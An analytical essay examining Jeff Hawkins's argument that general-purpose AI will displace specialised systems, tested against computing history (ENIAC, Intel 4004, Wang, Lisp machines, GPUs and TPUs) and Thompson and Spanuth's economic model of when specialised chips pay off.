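# Will general-purpose AI displace specialised systems? The argument from the history of computers

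## The argument and what it claims

A general-purpose system is one that people can put to new tasks with a program, a prompt or further training, without redesigning it. A specialised system is designed for one task or a narrow family of tasks. A laptop is general-purpose, while a pocket calculator is specialised. Similarly, in artificial intelligence (AI), some programs only play chess, while a chatbot such as ChatGPT drafts letters and writes computer code.

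Many of the earliest electronic computers were dedicated machines. General-purpose computers later replaced nearly all of them, and some writers on AI infer that general-purpose AI will displace specialised AI in the same way. Jeff Hawkins argues this explicitly in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). Hawkins co-founded the handheld-computer makers Palm and Handspring, and in 2005 he founded Numenta, where he led research on the neocortex, the outer part of the brain.

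### Hawkins's two reasons

Hawkins starts with the early days of computing. The word "computer" originally meant a person who calculated by hand, and the first electronic machines took over particular jobs from such people. The best machine for decrypting messages could do nothing else. The mathematician Alan Turing and other pioneers argued for a universal machine, one that could do any task it was programmed to do. For some years engineers built computers of many kinds, including analogue machines and machines that needed rewiring for each job. Universal machines then became dominant, which Hawkins attributes to the market. He concedes that a custom chip can still do any particular task faster or with less power, but designers usually pick the general-purpose computer because it costs less and is more convenient.

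Hawkins expects AI to go the same way, so that "most intelligent machines will be universal", and he gives two reasons. One is that when many people use the same design, engineers put more effort into improving it and its supporting ecosystem, so its cost and performance improve quickly. Hawkins regards this cycle as the underlying cause of the exponential growth in computing power in the late twentieth century.

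The other reason is flexibility. Hawkins writes that some of the most important future applications will involve problems that nobody anticipated and will need novel solutions. He thought the dedicated deep learning systems of the time could not provide them. (Deep learning trains neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple connected units, on large numbers of examples.) A robot that paints cars in a factory should be fast, accurate and unchanging, so Hawkins recommends a single-purpose, unintelligent machine for that job. A team of robots building a habitat on Mars would have to use a variety of tools in an unstructured environment and improvise fixes when something went wrong, which he thinks would require general-purpose intelligence. Later in the book he adds that a dedicated program can outperform humans indefinitely on static tasks, such as the board game Go, whose rules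 are fixed.

He also anticipates the reply that few uses resemble the Mars case. He answers that people once expected only a few high-value applications to need a general-purpose computer, and that they were wrong because computers became much cheaper and smaller. Hawkins predicts that general-purpose AI will become dominant in the latter part of this century. Events in the 2020s cannot settle that prediction, but they can support or weaken his reasons for it.

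### The premises

The argument breaks down into five premises and a conclusion:

1. Universal computers replaced almost all dedicated computers, although a custom design could still beat them at any single task.
2. They did so because a widely shared design attracts more improvement than a dedicated one, which lowers its cost and raises its performance.
3. The same cycle operates in AI, so a shared AI design will gain on dedicated designs.
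4. Some of the most important future uses of AI will involve problems that the designers did not foresee.
5. A universal system can handle such problems, and a dedicated system cannot.

Conclusion: most intelligent machines will be universal.

Premises 1 to 3 are the argument from cost, and premises 4 and 5 are the argument from flexibility. Either could hold without the other. The cost argument applies even to wholly predictable work. A toaster never has to handle a novel problem, but as Hawkins points out, it can contain a general-purpose microcomputer, presumably because a standard part is the cheap way to control it. The flexibility argument could hold even if general-purpose machines stayed expensive, but on its own it supports a weaker conclusion, because a claim about some of the most important uses is little evidence about most machines.

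The argument depends heavily on premise 3, that AI will change for "the same reason" that computers did, and Hawkins does little more than assert it. A better processor helped every program that ran on it. Improvements to a shared AI design may not spread as widely, depending on whether training that improves it at one task also helps it at others. The outcome also depends on how far ahead the dedicated systems start, which Hawkins does not quantify.

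In a later chapter, Hawkins supports premise 4 with the history of technology, where people first use an invention to replace something familiar and the uses nobody anticipated typically turn out to matter most. The internet, for example, began as a way to share files between scientific and military computers and went on to transform commerce and entertainment. But once somebody has discovered a new use, engineers can build a dedicated system for it, so this history favours general-purpose systems mainly while a use is still new. The Mars robots support Hawkins's case better because they face unforeseen problems while already at work, when it is too late to design another machine.

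### The machines Hawkins had in mind

Hawkins did not believe that the AI of 2021 was on its way to universality. "Nothing we call AI today is intelligent", he wrote, and his main complaint was that it was inflexible. A network that had learned to recognise a set of objects needed retraining from scratch, which could take days, before it could recognise one more. He knew of language networks, trained on almost the entire internet, that could continue a few words into a short paragraph. But he did not expect these, or any other deep learning network that did not model the world as a brain does, to reach human-like general intelligence.

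His universal machine would instead work on the same principles as the neocortex, which in his theory uses one basic learning procedure throughout. It would learn continuously and by moving its sensors. It would hold many models of each object and store what it learned in reference frames, which are like maps of where things lie relative to one another. Hawkins uses "universal" to mean that the machine can learn many things "without erasing its memory and starting over". He also allows for plenty of specialisation alongside the learning system. A drone that delivers emergency supplies would have built-in routines for stable flight and landing, and the learning system would work out which areas needed help most.

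Hawkins and his colleagues have begun to build such a learner. In *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Clay described an open-source "learning module" that users can copy many times and connect to a camera, a touch sensor or an ultrasound device. Hawkins called the approach very different from existing AI.

The spread of chatbots is therefore not the future Hawkins predicted, at least not in the form he expected. But his argument from cost requires only that very many people use the same design, however it works, so it applies equally well to a technology he thought would stop advancing.

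### The ladder of generality

A second version of the analogy places computers and AI models in a single history. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) describe progress in AI methods as a "ladder of generality", on which each rung reduces the work needed to make a machine do a new task.

Special-purpose hardware is at the bottom, since a new task requires a new machine. A programmable computer can be given a new task by changing its set-up, which on some early models meant changing the wiring. A stored-program computer holds its instructions in memory, so a new task requires only new software. Someone still has to work out that software step by step, which proved very laborious for tasks that call for expert judgement. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, a history of the field in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the "expert systems" of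 the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, whose builders tried to write down specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Experts and engineers could work together for years or even decades, and rules that made sense in isolation often went wrong when combined with many others.

Machine learning, the next step, replaces the rules with examples. To predict pneumonia, a developer collects records of patients with and without it, chooses which features of the records might matter, and runs an algorithm that looks for the relationship with the smallest prediction error. Choosing the features was slow, and a person had to translate a scan into terms such as "inflammation" before a program could use it. Deep learning removes most of this work because the network takes in the raw image, and its layers learn to detect lines and curves, then larger parts such as doors or street signs. Developers still typically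 trained each network to do one thing.

Pretrained models are higher still and reduce that labour too. Pretraining is a long first round of training on a very large body of general data, after which people can use the model for tasks that nobody trained it to do. A large language model (LLM), the kind behind ChatGPT, is pretrained to predict what comes next in a text. The training software compares each prediction with the actual continuation and adjusts the model's billions of numerical weights to reduce the error. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label the data.

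Predicting text well takes a surprising amount of knowledge. If a trophy would not fit into a suitcase "because it was too small", a reader needs a little common sense to see that "it" means the suitcase. According to *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, early versions of ChatGPT chose the trophy, while more recent ones choose correctly. The article's conjecture is that pretraining works so broadly because next-word prediction happened to be at the right level of difficulty, had plenty of free data, and could not be done well without learning a great deal about the world.

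The ladder highlights the work a person must do to apply a system, which Hawkins mentions only in passing as "convenience". A general model can attract users because it takes so little work to set up for a new job, even where a dedicated model would do the job better. A reduction in this work does not directly show how good the results are or how much the machine costs to run, so dedicated systems could keep an advantage in both however high the ladder goes.

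Narayanan and Kapoor also do not treat the ladder as a sign that superintelligence is close. They consider superintelligent AI "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) rejects "fast takeoff", the scenario in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. They expect the economic effects of AI to unfold over decades.

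### Four levels of generality

People who argue about general-purpose AI may mean the chip, the learning method, the trained model or the product.

| Level | What it is | General-purpose example | Specialised example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The processor that does the arithmetic | A laptop's central processor, which runs any program | A chip that runs only neural networks |
| Method | The procedure that produces the system's abilities | Neural-network training, which works for images, text and games | Hand-written rules for scoring chess positions |
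| Model | The trained system that results | A large language model | A network that only plays Go |
| Product | What the customer uses | A chatbot for any kind of question | A code editor with AI features |

A system can be general at one level and specialised at another. The toaster is a dedicated product with a general-purpose chip inside. Intel likewise first developed the 4004, a programmable chip, for a desktop calculator. An LLM is a general model, but much of its computation usually runs on chips specialised for neural-network arithmetic.

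Some researchers told Hawkins that neural networks were already universal, because one can train a network to play Go or to drive a car. He replied that the same network cannot do both, accepting that the method is general but denying that the trained model is. His reply is weaker now that a single pretrained LLM handles many unrelated tasks. But a model whose weights stay fixed after training still falls short of his full definition, because it does not go on learning as a brain does.

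In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sees a "big gap" between model and product. He gives the LLM as an example of a method and the AI code editor as an example of a product. He remarks that a model able to pass the bar exam is not yet a useful product for lawyers, since lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

Developers have two common ways to turn a general model into a specialised product. The first is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on data from one domain, such as radiology reports. This changes the weights, and the result counts as a specialist model even though most of its training was general. The second is to leave the weights alone and work on the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. In a code editor, the harness passes the relevant files to the model, runs the tests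 and feeds back the error messages. This makes the product specialised while the model remains general.

These techniques make it harder to say whether general-purpose or specialised AI has prevailed. If every industry ended up with its own fine-tuned version of the same few LLMs, the shared method would have prevailed, much as Turing's design did, but specialist models would still be doing the work.

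### Three senses of displacement

"Displacement" can mean better results, lower cost or a larger share of use. A general model displaces a dedicated translation program in results if it makes fewer errors when translating the same contracts. It displaces the program on cost if a firm can get an acceptable translation for less money, including the cost of setting up the system. It displaces the program in share of use if most customers translate with it, which could happen simply because their office software includes it, even if the dedicated program were better and cheaper.

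Hawkins's account of computers is about cost and market share. He says that custom hardware can still beat a universal computer on speed or power at any particular task, but that universal computers took the market anyway. So a specialist model beating a general one on a benchmark (a standard test) does not refute the analogy. When general models beat specialists on quality, they do better than the history of computers would suggest. Stronger evidence against the argument from cost would be specialist models that keep their customers for years while general models improve, and that earn enough to pay for their own development.

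## The record of general-purpose and specialised computers

Hawkins's first two historical premises are that universal computers beat specialised ones, and that they did so because many customers paid to improve a shared design. The famous cases largely support the first premise up to about 2005, but chip makers have since returned to specialised processors on a large scale. The cases support the second premise less consistently.

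### ENIAC and the stored program

A team at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC for the US Army between 1943 and 1945. It was universal in theory, but its users had to turn it into a different machine for each calculation. They plugged cables between several dozen units and set switches on each, so that a pulse from one unit would start the next. A first-hand account on Columbia University's computing history site describes thousands of wires, which took several days to plug in and many more to check. The operators typically changed problems only once every few weeks.

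In the spring of 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann realised that ENIAC's existing parts could imitate a simpler design, in which a computer reads its instructions one after another from memory. Staff would wire the machine once to carry out a fixed list of basic instructions, each with a two-digit code. Users could then program it just by setting a series of these codes on banks of switches that had originally held tables of numbers. Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014), in *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"*, reconstruct the conversion from the machine's logbook. The first adequate demonstration took place on 12 April 1948. Faults then delayed the work until the physicist Nicholas Metropolis slowed the machine's clock from 100 to 60 kilohertz, and by 10 May ENIAC had completed a simulation of nuclear chain reactions for the Los Alamos laboratory.

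The conversion made ENIAC much slower. By Haigh and colleagues' figures, an addition took 200 microseconds before and 1,200 afterwards, so the old wiring was still better for any calculation already set up. The staff kept the new system anyway. They left its instructions almost unchanged for five years and had used it on about 75 problems by August 1952. In February 1949, after von Neumann protested, they ignored an order to restore the old wiring for ballistics, ENIAC's original work.

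ENIAC was a single machine with no market of customers whose payments could fund improvements, so this case doesn't support Hawkins's second premise. It fits the ladder of generality better, because people gave up a sixfold speed advantage to avoid days of preparation. The new way of programming did make the later market possible. Thompson and Spanuth (2018) write in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that von Neumann's design is still the basis of virtually all universal computers.

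### Busicom's calculator and the Intel 4004

The market for universal single-chip processors began with an order for calculator parts. In April 1969 Intel, a new company that planned to make its money selling memory chips, agreed to make a set of chips for the Japanese firm behind Busicom calculators. Thompson and Spanuth describe this as a choice between a chip that could run only one calculator and a processor that could run anything.

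Faggin, Hoff and their fellow designers wrote in 1996 that Busicom's design was already programmable. It kept instructions in permanent memory, so the same chips could be used in several models of calculator, billing machine and cash register. But the instructions were specialised for those machines' work and needed complicated circuits.

Marcian Hoff, Intel's contact for the Busicom engineers, worried about the cost of their design, which called for seven chips (eight according to *Chip Hall of Fame*, Cass 2018) with so many connections that they needed large, expensive packages. He also worried about staff, because Intel had few people who could design the chips. He proposed a small general-purpose processor with simpler instructions, which a program could combine to do what Busicom's circuits did directly. Busicom's managers chose it in October 1969 for its simplicity and flexibility.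 Intel produced the first working version, the 4004, with about 2,300 transistors, in January 1971.

The feedback cycle nearly failed to start. Intel's contract gave Busicom exclusive rights to the chips, and many people at Intel thought the 4004 was useful mainly for calculators. Federico Faggin, who had led the detailed design, used one to control a chip-testing machine to show his managers that it had other uses. When Busicom got into financial difficulty and needed lower prices, Intel offered a discount in exchange for the right to sell the chips to others. By May 1971 Intel had that right, except for desktop calculators. Even then, Hoff and his colleague Stanley Mazor feared that customers used to larger computers would find the 4004 too weak.

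Once the market existed, it grew much as Hawkins describes. Thompson and Spanuth cite an estimate that processor performance has improved about 400,000-fold since 1971, and report that Intel spent $183 billion on research and factories in one decade. No maker of calculator chips could have earned that much back from calculators. This is the best evidence for the second premise, but it comes from after the 4004 reached the market and does not explain why Busicom picked a general-purpose design.

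At about the same time, the American firm Mostek also turned another Busicom design into a dedicated chip, the MK6010, which the Old Calculator Museum's *Nippon Calculating Machine Co., Ltd. (Busicom) Model 120-DN Exec Desktop Calculator* calls the first commercial "calculator on a chip". Trinity College Dublin's *Early calculator chips* (2025) dates its release to January 1971, the month the 4004 first worked. That summer Busicom began making the LE-120A, which used a single-chip design from Mostek. The Computer History Museum's *Busicom Handy LE-120A calculator* counts it among the first truly pocket-sized electronic calculators. The desktop calculator for which Intel had built the 4004 needed ten chips, one processor and nine others for memory and connections. The dedicated chip was the better choice for a pocket calculator because the customer wanted a small machine that only had to calculate.

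The 4004's designers thought their chip would be used mainly for controlling other equipment, and did not expect it to lead to personal computers. Measured by the number of chips made, they were right about the main use. Faggin and colleagues report that by 1995 manufacturers were making a few billion microcontrollers (processors with their memory and connections on the same chip) a year, and that over half were still 4-bit devices about as capable as the 4004 and its companion chips. Microwave ovens and computer keyboards contained them, much like Hawkins's toaster.

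### Dedicated word processors

Office word processing went from general-purpose machines to dedicated ones and back. *Remembering the Office of the Future*, a 2006 history, describes a Boston law firm that replaced three automatic typewriters with a minicomputer in 1970. A minicomputer was a relatively small and cheap general-purpose computer, so the firm could also have used it for accounts.

During the 1970s, however, dedicated word processors became the more important product. Each was a computer sold with a screen, a printer and software for editing documents. Vydec's model of 1973 cost $18,000 and could display a full page of text. In 1976 Wang Laboratories introduced a range whose largest system connected up to 14 workstations and printers to a shared hard disk. Ordinary personal computers took many years to share files as easily. Before they started programming, Wang's designers wrote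 the user manual and revised it until they believed a secretary could use the system with minimal training.

According to History of Information, about 80% of the 2,000 largest American corporations used Wang's word processors by the mid-1980s, but by 1992 the market had gone to the personal computer and Wang was bankrupt. Wang's dedicated machines were expensive. Even the Wangwriter, a relatively affordable model, cost around $7,000 in 1980. A personal computer could also run programs besides word processors. NDTV's *How not to stay on top*, a newspaper commentary on the company's fall, argues that its founder, An Wang, clung to the idea that people mainly wanted computers for word processing.

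Faster chips alone cannot explain this outcome, because Wang had them too. Its 1976 word processors used Intel 8080 processors, and *Remembering the Office of the Future* describes such machines as having essentially the hardware of a personal computer. Word processors and personal computers differed in their software and in what the buyer could add later. Personal computers did benefit from a feedback cycle, but it depended on the number of people writing programs for them as well as on the processor.

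Wang's own decisions also complicate the case. BizTech (2017) quotes Bloomberg's judgement that the founder undid the company by concentrating on hardware instead of software, and on word processors and minicomputers instead of personal computers. The NDTV commentary also calls his decision to make his son chief executive foolish. A better-run Wang might have sold its own personal computers, which would have saved the company but probably not the dedicated word processor.

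Quach (2024) writes in *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard* that mobile phones quickly overtook the PalmPilot, Hawkins's pocket organiser of the 1990s, because phones could do more useful things.

### Lisp machines and vector supercomputers

Lisp machines fit Hawkins's account more closely. Lisp was a programming language that many AI researchers used, and it ran poorly on the standard computers of the 1970s. One reason is that a Lisp variable can hold a number at one moment and a list the next, so the computer has to keep checking the data's type. Lisp machines stored a few extra bits with each item to mark its type, and their circuits did the checking. Symbolics, the best-known maker, launched its first model in 1981. It also supplied an operating system with windows and powerful programming tools when, according to the University of Lübeck, others provided only command lines.

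By 1987 Symbolics was in crisis. Sun, Apollo and other companies were selling workstations, which were powerful desktop computers with standard processors from Intel or Motorola. Those processors improved quickly because their makers had far more customers than Symbolics. Perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines of all brands existed in 1988. Programmers also found ways to make Lisp run almost as well on ordinary processors as on a Lisp machine, which was good enough for most purposes. The workstation makers could share software written for the Unix operating system, whereas Symbolics had to develop its own. The dedicated design lasted longest as an add-on card with a Lisp processor that fitted inside an Apple Macintosh.

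A Lisp machine could run any kind of program, although its hardware was specialised for one language. A customer who left it for a workstation was moving from one general-purpose computer to another. The case therefore shows the value of a shared processor more clearly than the value of generality.

Vector supercomputers also lost to general-purpose processors. A vector machine applies one operation to a whole row of numbers at a time, which suits scientific simulations. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* reports that custom vector machines from companies such as Cray dominated early supercomputing. A new custom chip cost tens of millions of dollars to develop, and general-purpose processors improved so quickly that the chip's advantage soon disappeared. Some customers kept buying vector machines, and the Japanese company NEC was still making them in 2018.

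### The universal home motor

Household appliances followed the opposite course. In 1917 a sewing machine with a built-in electric motor cost $35, which Thompson and Spanuth estimate was 28% of an average household's monthly income. The Hamilton-Beach company sold a separate "home motor" for $11.50, which people could attach to the hand-driven appliances they already owned. In principle, the company could have used the revenue to make the motor cheaper and stronger until every appliance maker adopted it. Instead, manufacturers built a different motor into each kind of appliance. The home motors of 1919 supplied between 41 and 70 watts. By 2017 a small hand-held fan had a 4-watt motor and a blender had a 1,400-watt motor.

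Thompson and Spanuth attribute the difference between motors and computers mainly to how fast each improved. If motors had improved as fast as processors, a single design might have been strong enough for a blender and cheap enough for a fan. Because motors improved more slowly, powerful ones remained too expensive to put in everything.

The explanation is plausible, but motors and processors differ in other ways. A household with one motor had to detach it from the sewing machine before using it to beat eggs, whereas a computer can switch programs without anyone moving anything. People therefore probably preferred built-in motors once they could afford several. Cheap processors also ended up inside individual appliances, but different appliances can share the same processor design. A manufacturer can put the same microcontroller in a microwave oven and a keyboard and load different software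 on each, but a 4-watt motor is too weak to crush ice, whatever software controls it.

### Which cases people remember

These examples from the history of computing are an incomplete sample of the contests between dedicated and general-purpose machines. ENIAC and the 4004 are famous because they led to the computers that people use now. Dedicated designs that no general-purpose rival ever threatened seldom appear in the story, because their survival needs no explanation. Thompson and Spanuth mention one in passing, the radio tags that identify goods. Failed universal devices, such as the home motor, have also been largely forgotten. A tally of the famous cases therefore cannot give the probability that the next dedicated system will lose.

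Word processors, Lisp machines and vector supercomputers all lost ground in roughly the same period, largely to products based on the same fast-improving microprocessors, so these three cases are closer to one observation than to three separate ones. If the electric motor is the second observation, there is one technology on each side of the argument.

Whether general-purpose or specialised computers seem to be winning also depends on the date. In 1980, dedicated word processors were taking business from minicomputers, and an observer might have concluded that offices preferred specialised machines. By 2000, the vector supercomputer seemed to have lost out, but a few years later a very similar idea became the basis of modern AI.

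### The return of specialised processors

That idea came back in the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that companies originally developed to draw images on computer screens. A screen contains a very large number of points that need similar calculations, so a GPU does thousands of simple calculations at once. Thompson and Spanuth compare a GPU with an ordinary computer's central processor (CPU):

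| | CPU (Intel Xeon E5-2690v4) | GPU (Nvidia P100) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations in parallel | 28 | 3,584 |
| Clock speed | 2.6 to 3.5 GHz | 1.1 GHz |
| Data moved to and from memory per second | 76.8 GB | 732 GB |
| Wait for data from the nearest memory | 5 to 12 clock cycles | 80 clock cycles |

The GPU is slower at each step and waits longer for data, but it does over a hundred times as many calculations in each step. So it is better for work that divides into many independent parts, and worse when each calculation depends on the previous one or when the data it needs is unpredictable. More generally, Thompson and Spanuth say that specialised chips do best when a task allows a lot of parallel work, follows a regular pattern, rarely needs data from memory and does not require precise arithmetic. Training a neural network meets these conditions well.

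GPUs helped neural networks to their breakthrough in 2012. Researchers had largely lost interest in neural networks in the mid-1990s because even a modest one required too much computation. In the ImageNet contest, in which programs labelled photographs, the best program of 2011 got 25.8% of the images wrong. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network trained on GPUs, got 16.4% wrong. Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, later estimated that AlexNet ran more than 35 times as fast on its GPUs as on a CPU. AlexNet also differed from its rivals in its learning method, so the fall in errors does not measure the effect of the hardware alone.

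The GPU succeeded even though most software cannot run on it, but it needed a large market. The Next Platform points out that GPUs already sold in large numbers to people who played computer games, and that those customers had paid for much of the chip's development before AI researchers needed it. So a feedback cycle can improve a specialised design too if enough people buy it. Hawkins's second premise conflates being universal with having many users.

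Software also affected how widely specialised chips were used. For years almost every computer contained a GPU, but few people used one for anything except graphics because it was difficult to program. Nvidia then created CUDA, a system that made this easier, and the number of applications grew. Other specialised chips had no comparable system. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell processor, whose first major use was in the PlayStation 3 games console in 2006. They discontinued the line three years later, partly because programmers found it hard to use.

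Google developed a chip more specialised than the GPU, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which runs only neural networks. In 2013 its engineers had calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres to run the neural networks. Experts put the cost of developing the TPU at tens of millions of dollars. Google claimed that the gain in performance equalled seven years of ordinary progress in chips.

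Bitcoin mining is an even more extreme case of specialisation. Miners compete to repeat one calculation as many times as possible, and those who use less electricity to do it make more money. The calculation does not change from year to year, so miners can use chips that do nothing else. In Hawkins's terms, it is a static task, like Go.

In phones, the battery was the main reason to specialise. Thompson and Spanuth found that universal processors covered less than 20% of the area of an iPhone chip in 2018, and that their share had held steady or fallen over eight generations of the phone. Separate circuits handled graphics, motion and neural networks, because each used less power at its job than a universal processor would have. Yet the phone as a product became more general during those years, and smartphones had already overtaken the PalmPilot. Whether the smartphone counts as a victory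 for generality therefore depends on whether one looks at the product or the chip.

Supercomputers also moved towards specialised processors. Until 2010 only a handful of the machines on the Top500, a list of the world's 500 most powerful computers, had them. The share of newly listed machines with such processors then rose by about three percentage points a year. In 2018, for the first time, specialised processors provided more of the newly added computing power than universal ones did. On the November 2025 list, the four fastest machines, El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER, got most of their computing power from GPUs or from chips that combine a GPU with a CPU.

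All of these systems kept a universal processor. A GPU usually needs a CPU to run the operating system and supply it with work. Chip designers have also combined the two kinds of circuit. Nvidia added units for neural-network arithmetic to its GPUs so that one product could serve both scientific simulation and AI, and CPU makers have added blocks for encryption and graphics. In the 1980s a buyer often had to choose between a dedicated machine and a universal one, but a phone or server now contains both kinds of processor, and the way they divide the work has changed. Universal chips had also begun to improve more slowly, which made specialised ones worth more to buyers.

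### Specialised chips for general models

AI chips have become a very large business. Nvidia reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter to 26 October 2025, including $51.2 billion from data centres. Broadcom, which helps Google and others design custom AI chips, reported AI revenue of $20 billion for its 2025 financial year, including networking equipment. The figures cover different products and periods, but they suggest that the more flexible GPU still had a much larger market than custom chips.

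Large customers nevertheless use several designs. Anthropic said in October 2025 that it planned to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, alongside Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Its main product is Claude, a general-purpose chatbot, so it was using all three kinds of specialised processor for the same family of general models.

Chips could become more specialised while models became more general because so many AI tasks came to rely on the same kind of calculation. Before 2012 the winning programs in image recognition used methods such as support vector machines and Fisher vectors, and a chip designed for one of these would have been little use for the others. Every ImageNet winner from AlexNet onwards used deep learning, and by 2018 developers of speech recognition and machine translation had adopted it too. Many of them later settled on the transformer, a type of neural network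 from Google researchers that, as Quach explains, lets developers build larger and larger networks. Nearly all the work in running a transformer is multiplying large grids of numbers, whether the user wants a poem or computer code, so a chip that does this quickly will speed up both.

Specialising a chip is usually risky because customers may want a new task after the manufacturer has fixed the circuits. An LLM reduces this risk because a new task usually requires only a new prompt, and the chip does the same arithmetic as before. In this respect, hardware gives little support to the idea that general and specialised systems must compete, because each has made the other more useful.

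Some companies have taken specialisation much further. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that can run only transformers. In early 2026 another start-up, Taalas, presented a chip with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. A customer who wants a different model needs a different chip, much as an early calculator maker needed new circuits for a new calculator. Sohu depends on transformers staying dominant, and Taalas's approach depends on customers keeping the same model long enough to repay the cost of the chip. Neither announcement shows that enough customers will do so.

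Existing chips also influence which kinds of AI researchers pursue. Sara Hooker, then at Google, named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Researchers had worked out many of the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but the CPUs of the time were badly suited to them. Neural networks became more successful once researchers began to run them on chips developed for computer games.

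Hooker's argument gives a less favourable account of the universal processor's success. While universal chips were improving quickly, few companies had a reason to build anything else, and work on ideas poorly suited to those chips was delayed. A shared design attracts improvement, as Hawkins says, but the improvement mostly helps the work that the design already does well. The universal processor's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it was the best available idea.

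Hawkins's own project may face this problem. He told Quach that there was "pent up demand for something outside of transformers", but today's AI chips are built to multiply large grids of numbers, which suits transformers. If his learning modules need a different kind of calculation, they will be at a disadvantage on these chips, and a disappointing result could be due to the chips as much as the theory.

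## An economic model of when specialising pays

Dedicated computers mostly lost while general-purpose processors were improving quickly, and specialised chips returned after that improvement slowed. In a 2018 working paper and a shorter 2021 article, Thompson and Spanuth used an economic model to turn this pattern into a rule for how big a head start a specialised chip needs to be worth buying. Hawkins's argument leaves out the size of the head start. With some changes, the rule also applies to AI models.

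### The feedback cycle

In the early 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described the cycle behind Hawkins's argument in a paper on what they called general purpose technologies. Many industries can use such a technology, it keeps improving, and its improvement gives those industries a reason to innovate too. For example, a faster processor makes more ambitious software worth writing, and the new software gives people a reason to buy the next processor.

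Computers were first sold to a few customers, such as the military and the space programme, who would pay a great deal for them. Each round of improvement then brought in more industries. Most products go through a cycle like this until their market is full or they become too hard to improve. A general purpose technology can continue the cycle for decades because new industries keep adopting it.

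The cycle can also fail. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) explains that the technology's makers and its users each gain most from investing when the other side invests. If programmers don't expect faster chips, they write less demanding software, and chip makers then have less reason to produce faster chips. The same technology can therefore either grow or stagnate.

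Vannuccini and Prytkova doubt that AI fits this model. Like Hawkins, they objected that each neural network was tied to one task, which is less true now. They also describe AI as a system of algorithms, computing power, data and defined problems, each with its own suppliers and rate of progress. That point still matters because improving a shared part, such as chips, can help specialist models as much as general ones.

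### One specialised chip or several universal ones

Suppose a buyer has one kind of calculation to run. A specialised chip is faster at first, but it costs more because its maker has to recover the design cost from fewer customers. For the same money, the buyer could get a series of universal chips, each better than the last. Thompson and Spanuth compare the total work done under each choice over the period in which the two cost the same.

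| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P_s | Performance of the specialised chip | |
| P_u | Performance of the universal chip at the start | |
| λ | Yearly improvement in universal chips' performance per dollar | 48% or 8% |
| r | The same improvement as a continuous rate, ln(1 + λ) | 0.392 or 0.077 |
| T | Years over which the two choices cost the same | From the formula below |
| m | Years for which a buyer keeps each universal chip | 4 |
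| κ | Cost of manufacturing one chip of either kind | $50 |
| F | Fixed cost of developing the specialised chip | $30 million |
| N | Number of specialised chips produced | |

The specialised chip's performance stays the same for T years, so it does P_s × T units of work. The universal option starts at P_u and grows at the rate r. Its total work is the area under that rising curve:

P_u × (e^(rT) − 1)/r

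Specialising pays if P_s × T is at least this large. Dividing both sides by P_u × T gives the rule:

P_s/P_u ≥ (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

The right-hand side is the break-even advantage, which is the average performance of universal chips over the whole period divided by their performance at the start. If universal chips stopped improving, this ratio would be 1, and a specialised chip that was even slightly faster would do more work for the same money.

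T depends on the prices of the two chips. If a specialised chip costs three times as much as a universal one, and universal chips last four years, then T is twelve years. Thompson and Spanuth assume that both makers add the same percentage markup to their costs, so the markup cancels out. Intel's accounts suggested that its fixed costs per chip were about as large as its manufacturing costs, which makes the cost of a universal chip 2κ. A specialised chip costs κ plus its share of the development cost, F/N. So:

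T = m × (κ + F/N)/(2κ) = (m/2) × (1 + F/(κN))

The inputs are rough. The $50 is Intel's manufacturing costs of about $20 billion divided by the 400 million processors it sold in 2015. The $30 million is for a chip made with an older manufacturing process, whereas a leading-edge design cost about $80 million in 2018. The number of chips required is proportional to F, so using the leading-edge figure would multiply all the results below by about 2.7.

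Thompson and Spanuth take λ from an official American price index that adjusts for quality. It shows processors' performance per dollar improving by 48% a year in 2000–2004, 29% in 2004–2008 and 8% in 2008–2013. At 48% a year, performance per dollar grows 50-fold in ten years, while at 8% it about doubles.

The slowdown had a physical cause. Until about 2005, manufacturers could run a chip faster each time they shrank its transistors, without producing more heat per unit of area. After that, electricity leaking through the transistors made chips too hot to speed up in the same way.

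### A tenfold speed-up

Thompson and Spanuth consider a tenfold advantage realistic because Google's TPU achieved about that much across a range of applications. At λ = 48%, such a chip needs a market of about 167,000 chips. Each chip then costs about $230, made up of about $180 for development and $50 for manufacturing. A universal chip costs $100 on the same basis, so the price of one specialised chip would buy 2.3 universal ones, which would last about 9.2 years at four years each.

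Multiplying 9.2 by 0.392 gives an rT of about 3.6. The break-even advantage is therefore (e^3.6 − 1)/3.6, or about 10. The universal chips catch up after almost six years and finish about 37 times as fast as they began. The extra work the specialised chip does before they catch up just makes up for its shortfall afterwards.

At λ = 8%, universal chips take about 30 years to catch up with a tenfold advantage. The specialised chip can therefore carry a much larger share of the development cost, and a market of about 27,000 is enough. Thompson and Spanuth give these break-even numbers of chips:

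| Specialised chip's initial advantage | λ = 48% (2000–2004) | λ = 8% (2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |

(The formula gives about 84,000 for the twofold case at 8%, a trivial difference.)

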